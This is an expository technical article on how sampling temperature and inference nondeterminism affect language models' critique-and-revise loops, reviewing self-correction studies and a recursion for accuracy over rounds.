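# Sampling randomness in critique-and-revise loops for language models

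## The loop and the places where randomness enters it

In a critique-and-revise loop, a language model writes a draft, comments on it in a critique, and then uses the critique to write a revision. One critique and the revision that follows it make up a round. The loop often runs for several rounds, with each revision becoming the draft for the next, and the sequence of drafts from one run is its trajectory. The loop does not change the model itself, so any improvement comes from giving the model the earlier draft and the critique as input. Developers use these loops for program code, essays, mathematics problems and longer tasks for software agents.

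Two runs of the same loop on the same task can produce quite different drafts and critiques. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, usually with some randomness. Each step's output becomes the next step's input, so one different word in a draft can lead to a different critique and then a different final text.

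### The loop in Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, set out the loop in an early and very plain form. One model M does all the work under three prompts. Write x for the task, d for a draft, c for a critique, and ‖ for joining texts end to end:

d₀ = M(draft prompt ‖ x)

cₜ = M(critique prompt ‖ x ‖ dₜ)

dₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt ‖ x ‖ d₀ ‖ c₀ ‖ … ‖ dₜ ‖ cₜ)

The critique step receives only the current draft. The revision step receives the whole history, on the theory that the model will avoid repeating past mistakes it can see. After each critique, a stopping rule ends the loop if it has run for a set number of rounds or if the critique contains a signal such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.

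One of their examples is a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. The draft adds them one by one. The critique calls this slow and recommends the formula N(N+1)/2, and the revision uses it.

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. With GPT-4, the score for writing a sentence that contains a long list of required words rose from 15 to 45 percent, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. Its score on school mathematics barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the model's failure to notice errors. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of mathematics answers. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from the loop on the same problems, but it gained 4.8 points when an outside source identified which answers were wrong.

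They also read 35 cases in which the loop had failed to improve a program or a mathematics answer. The critique proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 percent of them and mislocated the error in another 33 percent. The model misapplied good advice in only 6 percent. If that pattern holds elsewhere, random variation in the critique could do more harm than random variation in the rewrite, although the study did not vary either one.

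On average, each additional round improved the output, but by less than the round before. The required-words score, averaged over the three models, rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7. Scores could still fall within a single trajectory. In one attempt to invent an acronym, the model rated its four successive versions 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For that task, the program kept the highest-rated version instead of the last one.

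### Temperature, greedy decoding and top-p

Temperature, written T, is the number by which the software divides the token scores before it turns them into probabilities. If token i has score yᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(yₖ/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens k in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
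|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 1.5 | 56.3% | 28.9% | 14.8% |

Changing the temperature T changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. The odds of one token against another are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference in their scores. For the top two tokens in the table, the odds are about 148 to 1 at T = 0.2 and about 2 to 1 at T = 1.5.

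Long texts still vary at low temperature. If every position had the scores in the table, a run of 100 tokens at T = 0.2 would contain at least one departure from the top choice about 49 percent of the time. In real text, one token is far ahead at most positions, but two are nearly tied at a few. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but has little effect on near ties. With a score gap of 0.01, two tokens still split about 51 to 49 at T = 0.2.

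Greedy decoding removes these too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as taking the highest-scoring token at every step. This is the limit of the formula as the temperature T approaches 0. The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0, and most software treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding.

Top-p, or nucleus sampling, cuts off the unlikely tokens. AWS's *Request and Response* describes it as adding up the probabilities from the most likely token downwards and discarding everything after the total reaches p. Top-p interacts with temperature. If the software applies temperature first and p is 0.9, the third token in the table drops out at T = 1, where the first two already total 91 percent, but stays in at T = 1.5, where they total only 85 percent. AWS advises users to change only one of the two settings.

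In the Self-Refine study, Madaan and colleagues report using "greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.7" for every experiment. This is contradictory under these definitions, because a program either takes the top token or samples at 0.7. One experiment suggests that they sampled. To check whether refinement did more than produce extra attempts, they drew four separate ChatGPT outputs for each prompt, and human judges still preferred the refined text to all four. Greedy decoding would have made those four outputs nearly identical. Either way, they used a single setting throughout, so their results show what a loop can do but not how much randomness it should have.

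### Where chance enters

Take the summing function again and imagine running the loop twice. There are six places where the runs can part.

- The first draft. One run may open with the slow version and the other with the formula, in which case the second run has little left to correct.
- The critique. Given the same draft, the model may comment on speed in one run and on variable names in the other.
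- The verdict on whether to change anything. Many loops bury this in the critique, but it is a decision of its own. Two critiques can list the same faults, one ending in a request for changes and the other in approval.
- The rewriting. The same advice can lead to a correct formula or to one that is off by one.
- The choice among candidates. Some loops write several revisions, or keep all the old drafts, and then pick one. If a model does the picking, its ratings vary too.
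- The wording of the prompt. Two phrasings of one request give slightly different token scores from the first position on, and so can send even a greedy loop down two different paths.

Temperature directly affects the steps where the model generates text. It does not control how a developer phrased the prompt. The prompt also changes within the loop because it contains the earlier drafts, so a loop that samples only its first draft and then decodes greedily will still produce many different trajectories across runs.

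Most programs set one temperature for the whole loop, which makes it hard to tell from the final score how temperature affects each step. Suppose a team raises it from 0.2 to 1 and the final answers get worse. The first drafts may have been weaker, the critiques may have found faults in good answers, or the rewriting may have introduced errors. Two of these steps may also have got worse while the third got better.

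A standard identity from statistics shows what an experiment would need in order to separate them. Let S be the quality of the final text and d₀ the first draft. Then

Var(S) = Var(E[S | d₀]) + E[Var(S | d₀)]

Here Var(E[S | d₀]) is the variance that comes from starting with different drafts, and E[Var(S | d₀)] is the average variance that remains when the loop is rerun from the same draft. To measure both, a team has to save a set of drafts and run the loop several times from each. To measure the effect of the critique's temperature alone, it has to change only that temperature and keep the drafts and the revision setting fixed. The number of runs grows quickly, since three writing steps at three temperatures each make 27 combinations before any repeats.

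### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Setting the temperature to 0 everywhere removes the random draw, but it does not guarantee that the scores will be the same each time.

Computers round the results of additions, so the order of addition can matter. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. A model computes its token scores from very many such sums. A small rounding difference usually doesn't change which token scores highest, because the top token is well ahead, but it can swap the top two when they are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which greedy decoding picks "eggs" in one execution and "butter" in another, after which the two texts diverge.

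Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that the order of addition can change between two identical requests because the load on the server changes. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the software may split up and order its sums differently for a different batch size, so the calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but the user cannot control which batch a request lands in. The calculation therefore lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on the other requests in its batch. He and colleagues also argued that a common explanation, that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison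 (2025) quotes, they point out that a typical pass through a language model contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

Many large models have another source of randomness because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model contains sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. A last-digit change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert, which changes the results that follow by much more than a rounding error. Some designs also cap how many tokens an expert processes from one batch, so other users' requests can keep a token from reaching the expert the router chose.

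The best-known figures on how often this changes the text come from He and colleagues, who got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. With batch-invariant kernels (rewritten versions of the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor), all the runs matched. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by a company that sells code-editing models, repeats these results and puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 percent. That figure deserves some caution because the page is partly an advertisement.

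*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a smaller test that isolates the batch effect. The test ran one prompt on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with greedy decoding and varied only the batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged at token 58 from the output the prompt produced when run alone. In batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts, and in a mixed batch of 128, it matched exactly. This shows that batching can change the output, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often.

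*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) makes the widest comparison, testing greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Benchmark accuracy was unstable in BF16 and moderately variable in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding. In FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, it was almost perfectly reproducible. The effect can therefore change published scores as well as wording, and two laboratories with different hardware may fail to reproduce each other's greedy results.

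Repeated runs of a loop have more chances to diverge than repeated runs of a single answer. Four full rounds take nine model calls: one draft, four critiques and four revisions. If each call had a 5 percent chance of diverging, independently of the rest, only 63 percent of repeated runs would match throughout. A changed draft also goes into every later prompt, so one different token early on can alter everything after it.

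### Which models still let users set the temperature

For many of the leading models the question of what temperature to choose no longer arises. Their developers have taken the setting away.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons before answering. The restriction does not apply to GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so their users cannot set a temperature.

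Anthropic has also moved away from letting developers set the temperature. Its older API reference gave a range from 0 to 1, with values near 0 for analytical work and near 1 for creative work, and warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic rejects requests with a non-default temperature. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the parameter. In August 2026, Anthropic removed it from the main methods of its Python SDK, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*.

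Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping temperature at the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially on hard mathematics and reasoning. This advice reverses the old rule that precise work calls for a low temperature, and it bears directly on revision loops, although Google offers no measurements to support it. Google later began ignoring the parameter, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and says that future generations will return an error if it is set. For now, a team that sends temperature 0 and temperature 1 to Gemini 3.6 Flash will compare two samples from the same setting, and no error message will alert them.

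Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends adjusting the amount of reasoning or prescribing an output format instead of using temperature. Google also suggests putting explicit rules in the system instruction, which contains a developer's standing directions to the model. These measures narrow the range of acceptable outputs but do not make the model return the same output every time.

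Anyone who runs a model's downloaded weights on their own machines keeps full control over the sampling settings. Experiments on temperature inside a loop therefore have to use such models, older hosted models, or hosted models with reasoning switched off. The results may not carry over to the reasoning models that many people now use.

### What a deterministic loop requires

A loop produces the same trajectory every time only if its weights and prompts are fixed, every step uses greedy decoding, including the step that chooses among candidates, and the arithmetic does not depend on the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems with custom kernels that gave bit-identical outputs across repeated runs and changing batches. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an alternative, computing in FP32, which takes twice the memory of a 16-bit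 format and leaves a very small amount of variation. A user of a hosted model can arrange none of this, but can save the text of every step so that others can inspect the trajectory, and can run the loop several times and publish the spread of results.

A loop does not need a low temperature to be repeatable. Software draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and with the same seed and the same arithmetic, a loop at T = 1 is as repeatable as a greedy one. How random each step should be is a separate choice that has to depend on the loop's purpose.

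Someone who wants correct answers will look at error correction, which includes both the wrong answers a round fixes and the right ones it spoils. Diversity, the degree to which separate runs give different results, matters more for a writer looking for ideas, for debates among several models, and for agents that test many versions of a program and keep the best. Drift is unrequested change in a draft's meaning or content that builds up over rounds. It is the main worry for an editor whose text has to stay faithful to a source. A temperature that suits one of these uses may be quite wrong for another.

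## How temperature affects the decision to change a draft

A loop can fix a wrong draft only if the model decides to change it, but that decision can also spoil a draft that was already correct. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, analyse a loop that makes this decision explicit. The model first answers a question and explains its reasoning. It then writes a critique, which gives a verdict on whether the answer is correct and the reasons for that verdict. Finally, it writes a revision by answering the question again with everything it has written so far in the prompt.

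One of their questions is where to find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "field". When told to find problems with this answer, it pointed out that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify the answer, it kept "field".

### The verdict formula

Treat the verdict as a choice between two tokens, "yes" and "no", and let D = 1 stand for one of them. If a is the probability of that verdict at T = 1, its probability at temperature T is

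p(D = 1) = a^(1/T) / (a^(1/T) + (1 − a)^(1/T))

This is the usual temperature formula for a vocabulary of two tokens. Dividing the scores by T raises each probability to the power 1/T, and the denominator makes the two results add up to 1. The table applies the formula to two drafts. At T = 1, the right verdict has a probability of 0.7 for one draft and 0.4 for the other.

| Temperature | Chance of the right verdict if a = 0.7 | Chance of the right verdict if a = 0.4 |
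|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| T = 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| T = 0 (limit) | 1 | 0 |

As the temperature falls, the model gives its more likely verdict more often. Let a be the probability that the model gives the right verdict when sampling at T = 1. If a = 0.7, the more likely verdict is right, and greedy decoding removes a 30 percent chance of error. If a = 0.4, greedy decoding always gives the wrong verdict, while sampling at T = 1 would give the right one 40 percent of the time.

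Liu and colleagues use the formula to show that the variance of the verdict, p(1 − p), does not fall as the temperature rises. They conclude that a model at temperature 0 is less likely to give a wrong verdict. The variance result is correct, but the conclusion holds only for drafts on which the model's more likely verdict is right. On other drafts, lowering the temperature makes a wrong verdict more likely.

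They also argue that random changes tend to hurt. Suppose a model correctly answers a share λ of multiple-choice questions with k options each, and random errors change a share h of its answers to another option. Its accuracy falls by hλ from right answers that change and rises by h(1 − λ)/(k − 1) from wrong answers that become right. With λ = 0.76, k = 5 and h = 0.1, it loses 7.6 percentage points and gains 0.6. The loss exceeds the gain whenever the model does better than guessing. But this assumes that right and wrong answers are equally likely to change, and a model with some ability to judge its own work would change wrong answers more often.

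A real set of tasks contains drafts of both kinds. Suppose there are 100 drafts, with a = 0.7 for the right verdict on 60 of them and a = 0.4 on the other 40. Greedy decoding gives the right verdict on exactly 60. Sampling gives it on 58 on average at T = 1 and on 63 at T = 0.5. T = 0.5 does best here because it gets most of the 60 right and still gets some of the other 40 right. The best temperature therefore depends on how often the model favours the wrong verdict and how strongly.

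In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Reflexion, a loop in which the model judges its own answer and tries again only if it judges the answer wrong. With greedy decoding, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-1.5B judged its answers to all 300 mathematics questions correct, including those it had got wrong. The loop therefore never revised anything, and it produced no error message to reveal this. A model twice the size in the same family did trigger retries, and on the harder of the two benchmarks it did so most of the time. Mirzaei did not repeat the judgments at a higher temperature. Sampling might have produced some retries, but it is unclear whether the model would have retried the questions it had got wrong.

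### Verdicts before and after their reasons

The value of a depends partly on when the model gives its verdict. A model that opens its critique with "yes" or "no" has to choose before it has written any analysis, so the two options may be nearly equally likely. If it writes the analysis first, it usually only has to restate its conclusion. Liu and colleagues compare this to copying, which language models do with high confidence.

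Suppose the likelier verdict has a probability of 0.6 when it comes before the reasons and 0.99 when it comes after them. At T = 1, the model departs from its likelier verdict 40 percent of the time in the first case and 1 percent in the second. At T = 1.5, the formula gives about 43 and 4.5 percent. Greedy decoding removes all of these departures, so a change in temperature can help or hurt a loop much more when the verdict comes first.

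This argument applies only once the reasons are fixed, but the model samples those too. At a high temperature, it may write a mistaken objection and then give a verdict that follows from it. Putting the reasons first therefore moves some of the randomness into the reasons without necessarily removing it.

Liu and colleagues compared the two orders using GPT-3.5 at temperature 0 on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions with five answer options each. When the first answer included an explanation, accuracy rose from 75.9 to 76.0 percent with the verdict first and to 76.5 percent with the reasons first. When the first answer had no explanation, accuracy fell from 75.4 to 74.8 percent with the verdict first and rose to 75.9 percent with the reasons first. These small differences favour giving reasons first. The test may understate them, because GPT-3.5 strongly tended to give its verdict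 first and the prompt changed the order in only some of its responses.

### Temperature tests on CommonsenseQA

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions and GPT-4-Turbo on the first 200, using neutral prompts and seven temperatures from 0 to 1.5. In one version, they varied the temperature for the whole loop. In the other, they kept the first answers from temperature 0 and varied the temperature only for the verdict and the final answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first answer to the final one.

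| Temperature | GPT-3.5, whole loop | GPT-3.5, first answer fixed | GPT-4-Turbo, whole loop | GPT-4-Turbo, first answer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| 1.0 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| 1.2 | −2.3 | −3.0 | 0.0 | +4.5 |
| 1.5 | −1.8 | −3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The loop barely improved GPT-3.5's accuracy at temperature 0 and generally reduced it more as the temperature rose. The trend is clearest when the first answer is held fixed. When the temperature varied across the whole loop, final accuracy fell by 3.4 points between T = 0 and T = 1. Weaker first answers accounted for only 1.5 of those points, so a developer who tested temperature only on single answers would miss more than half of the drop.

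At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and 12 wrong answers to right ones. At temperature 1, it changed 50 right answers to wrong ones and 27 wrong answers to right ones. The higher temperature produced more changes in both directions, but about three quarters of the first answers were right, so more answers could change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Liu and colleagues give no error bars. The standard error of the 1.9-point loss at T = 1 is about 0.7 points, based on a rough calculation from these counts. The loss is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring temperatures could easily be noise.

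GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to temperature. With the first answer fixed, it gained at least 3 points at every temperature up to 1.2. In the whole-loop version, it made a large gain only at temperature 0, but this seems to be because its first answers there were unusually poor. They scored 81 percent, compared with 84.5 to 86.5 percent at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Correction raised the temperature 0 score to 84.5 percent, no better than the uncorrected answers at the higher temperatures. The gain also comes from only seven questions.

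Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the order of their critiques. GPT-3.5 seemed to give its verdict first, while GPT-4-Turbo seemed to begin with its reasons. This fits the formula, but GPT-4-Turbo is also a stronger model and may be more confident whichever comes first. Testing the explanation properly would require running one model in both orders at several temperatures. Mistral-7B, a smaller open-weight model, showed no clear trend either. It changed at most six right answers to wrong ones at any temperature.

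The version with fixed first answers nearly isolates the effect of temperature, since the draft and prompts stay the same. But it still varies the temperature of the verdict and the final answer together. A wrong final answer could come from a bad verdict or from a mistake in acting on a good one.

### The dispute over self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had reached a much more negative conclusion. When models reviewed and revised their own answers without outside help, their accuracy usually fell. The table gives accuracy before correction and after two rounds on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

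| Model | Temperature | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0 | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | 0 | 62.0 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 36.5 |

Liu and colleagues blame the nonzero temperature and the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems to find. Their results for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA allow a comparison of the two effects. The figures are again changes in accuracy in percentage points.

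| Prompt | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| "Find problems" | −7.6 | −8.8 |

The leading prompt lowers the score by about 7 to 8 points at either temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers it by 1 to 2 points with either prompt. The prompt therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the total difference, and temperature for the rest. GPT-4-Turbo was also sensitive to the prompt. At temperature 0 on the full benchmark, its score fell 10.6 points with the leading prompt and rose 0.5 with the neutral one.

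Neither factor explains the size of the loss that Huang and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA. With the same leading prompt at T = 1, accuracy fell by 37.7 points after one round in their experiment and by 8.8 points in the later one. The two teams list different versions of GPT-3.5, which may account for some or all of the 29-point difference.

The results at temperature 0 are harder for Liu and colleagues to explain. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 both lost accuracy with greedy decoding, even though their prompt was more balanced and told them to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Liu and colleagues reply that even this wording can influence a model because it mentions errors. Huang and colleagues also tried "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation". With that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo finished half a percentage point (one question in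 200) below its starting accuracy on both benchmarks, while Llama-2 still lost about 21 points on each.

For GPT-4-Turbo, the two teams' results nearly agree. With greedy decoding and a neutral prompt, one team found a half-point loss on CommonsenseQA and the other a half-point gain. Under the same conditions, Liu and colleagues found that each of their four main models gained about 0.6 to 1.1 points on average across six benchmarks. These settings kept the loop from lowering the models' scores much, but the models still found few of their own errors.

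Huang and colleagues say the underlying cause is that the models cannot reliably judge whether their reasoning is correct. In another experiment they replaced the model's verdict with the answer key, so that the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right. With GPT-3.5 still at T = 1, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. This gain shows the value of a perfect verdict, but it is little evidence of the model's skill at revising. Because the loop never changes a correct answer, even random changes can only raise accuracy. Random guessing among the four remaining options, without repeats, would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds, a gain of about 12 points.

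### Open-ended answers and planted errors

The best temperature can be higher when the task has no single right answer. In *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) compared Self-Refine with PIT, a model they trained to improve answers without writing a critique. They sampled the original answers at T = 1 and then varied only the temperature used to improve them. For people's requests for help, a separate scoring model compared 1,000 improved answers with the originals.

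Self-Refine improved the answers most at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8, while PIT did best at 0.4 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues found that Self-Refine at low temperature tended to keep the whole original answer and only add details to the end. Keeping the text was probably already the more likely output, and a low temperature made it even more likely. They had expected low temperatures to work better because a revision should follow the most reliable direction instead of exploring at random.

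PIT may have worked well at a lower temperature because of how it was trained. Its reward model gave a negative score to revisions identical to the original, which would have pushed PIT to make real changes. With each method at its best temperature, PIT beat Self-Refine by 9.2 points (win rate minus loss rate).

This experiment isolates the effect of randomness in the improvement step well, although for Self-Refine it varies the critique and the rewriting together. The choice of judge is a bigger weakness. In a separate comparison at T = 1, GPT-4's judgments favored Self-Refine over PIT by 3.9 points, while human judges favored PIT by 23.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's tendency to rate long, detailed answers highly. They did not have people judge the answers at each temperature, so the best temperature for human readers could be different.

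In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that temperature made little difference to whether models noticed errors. Tsui planted an error in text that the model appeared to have written, then let the model continue without asking it for a verdict, so any correction had to be unprompted. On school mathematics problems, 14 non-reasoning models reached the right answer 18.3 percent of the time on average at temperature 0 and 19.0 percent at 0.6. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the average at temperature 0 to 79.6 percent. As with the leading prompts, the words before the decision had a far larger effect than the temperature.

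Some models that almost never corrected themselves at temperature 0 did so a little more often at 0.6. On trivial questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, Mistral Small's correction rate rose from 4.2 to 12.2 percent. The verdict formula predicts this increase when the right decision is the less likely one, since greedy decoding never picks it and sampling sometimes does.

### Reasoning models

The advice to use temperature 0 is hard to apply to reasoning models, many of which no longer accept a temperature setting. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers who do recommend a temperature usually suggest one between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid looping. Google also warns of looping at lower values. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro's results at 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0, but the task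 was mental imagery, not self-correction.

Reasoning models are also better at catching their own errors. In Tsui's tests, non-reasoning models recovered from an error in their own text 64.5 percent less often, on average, than from the same error in a user's message. Reasoning models showed little or no such gap. Tsui attributes this to reasoning models' training data, which contains many examples of a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui compared temperatures only in the non-reasoning models.

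d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied temperature more directly in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained a small Qwen model to reason, sampled its work at temperatures of 0, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7, and looked for places where it switched approaches. On mathematics, it switched in 2.6 percent of attempts, and 14 percent of those attempts were right, compared with 33 percent of the rest. Part of the gap could arise because models switch more often on hard problems, but a gap of about 8 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for the problem.

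The gap on mathematics narrowed as the temperature rose, but changing course never became an advantage. On cryptic crosswords, changes of course were associated with better answers at low temperatures and worse ones at 0.7, but the overall association was not statistically significant after the same control. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that such changes don't reliably help at any temperature. They found a similar result on mathematics for GPT-4o at five temperatures up to 1. These are correlations, so they don't establish what a model would have answered if it hadn't changed course.

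When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the same problems again with a cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. They pooled the temperatures, so the result does not isolate the effect of randomness. The cue is about as leading as "find problems", which had lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, but the starting accuracy was very different. In mathematics, the second pass corrected about 23 percent of the wrong answers and made about the same share of the right answers wrong. Accuracy rose because the model had started with roughly twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

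## How gains and losses add up over rounds

When a loop runs for several rounds, each round starts with the mix of right and wrong answers left by the previous one. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure two probabilities. The keep rate k, which they call Confidence Level (CL), is the probability that a right answer is still right after a round. The fix rate f, which they call Critique Score (CS), is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. The loss rate is 1 − k.

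Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, with a keep rate of 0.90 and a fix rate of 0.20. One round keeps 54 of the 60 right answers and fixes 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so 62 are right afterwards.

A round raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, and this gets harder as accuracy rises because there are more right answers to spoil. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that the fix rate has to be more than 3 times the loss rate when accuracy is 75 percent, and more than 19 times when it is 95 percent. At 95 percent, even a perfect fix rate cannot make up for a loss rate above about 5.3 percent. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this especially affects reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

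### The recursion and its ceiling

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend this bookkeeping to many rounds by assuming that the two rates stay the same. If Aₜ is the accuracy after round t, then

Aₜ = k·Aₜ₋₁ + f·(1 − Aₜ₋₁)

Accuracy stops changing when Aₜ equals Aₜ₋₁. Solving for that value, written A*, gives

A* = f / (1 − k + f)

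Subtracting A* from both sides of the first equation shows how accuracy gets there:

Aₜ − A* = (k − f)·(Aₜ₋₁ − A*)

Each round therefore leaves a fraction k − f of the distance between accuracy and A*. A right draft normally leads to a right revision more often than a wrong draft does, so k − f lies between 0 and 1 and accuracy moves steadily towards A*, faster when k − f is smaller. A loop that starts above A* loses accuracy, so A* is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for loops that start below it.

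The table compares the loop from the example with a second loop that changes more answers in both directions.

| | k = 0.90, f = 0.20 | k = 0.85, f = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| After round 1 | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| After round 2 | 63.4% | 64.7% |
| After round 3 | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| After round 5 | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Ceiling | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Individual answers keep changing after accuracy reaches its ceiling, so a flat accuracy curve does not prove that the drafts have settled. In the first loop, about 7 of every 100 answers go from right to wrong in each round at the ceiling, and another 7 go from wrong to right. In the second loop, 10 change in each direction.

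### How well the recursion fits

Yang and colleagues tested the recursion with eight models on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. They asked each question again for five rounds and sampled five answers per question. They estimated k and f from a single round and used them to predict the rest of the curve.

Because of the cost, the experiments covered only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset. These included all eight models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and GLM4-9B-Chat on all eight datasets. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones, and accuracy approached the ceiling without passing it. The paper shows this match in graphs but doesn't report the average error.

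They also chose Llama3-8B-Instruct's first answers so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Its final accuracy was about the same each time, as the formula predicts. For multiple-choice questions, much of this result probably follows from the setup, because the team took the rates from the probabilities the model gave to each option, and repeatedly applying the same probabilities normally erases the effect of the starting point.

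*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) applies the same recursion to teams of models and treats the limit more cautiously, as an extrapolation that holds only if the rates stay constant.

### When more randomness would help

Dividing the top and bottom of the ceiling formula by 1 − k gives

A* = r / (1 + r), where r = f / (1 − k)

The ceiling depends only on r, the ratio of the fix rate to the loss rate. Both loops in the table have r = 2, so they share a ceiling of two thirds. More randomness in the revision step would therefore raise the final accuracy of a long loop only if it raised the fix rate proportionally more than the loss rate. This is a deduction from the formula, and Yang and colleagues did not test it by varying the temperature.

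The condition is easier to meet in a short loop that starts below its ceiling. The second loop is about one point ahead after two rounds, but its lead would disappear with more rounds. A developer who compares temperatures after a single round could therefore choose a setting that has no advantage later or has a lower ceiling.

To apply this test, a team has to record which answers changed, because accuracy before and after doesn't show how many answers were fixed and how many were spoiled. Huang and colleagues, for example, reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round on GSM8K. Reitich points out that the model could have fixed anywhere from none to all of its nine wrong answers, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones.

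Published rates also differ in what they count. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports its rates as shares of all answers, so they must be divided by the share that was right or wrong at the start before they are used in the recursion. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) reports an "overshoot rate", but this is not a true loss rate because the loop's own error detector decides when a revision has made an answer worse.

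### Measured ratios

Yang and colleagues (2024) measured both rates for 11 models, using the developers' default sampling settings. They also tried three prompts on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which provides real numbers for the ratio test. The table gives their results on GSM8K, where 71.0 percent of the model's first answers were correct. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Prompt | Keep rate | Fix rate | Fix rate ÷ loss rate | Ceiling |
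|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 91.7% | 44.9% | 5.4 | 84% |
| Suggest that the answer is probably right | 93.5% | 32.9% | 5.1 | 84% |
| "Are you sure?" | 77.7% | 47.9% | 2.1 | 68% |

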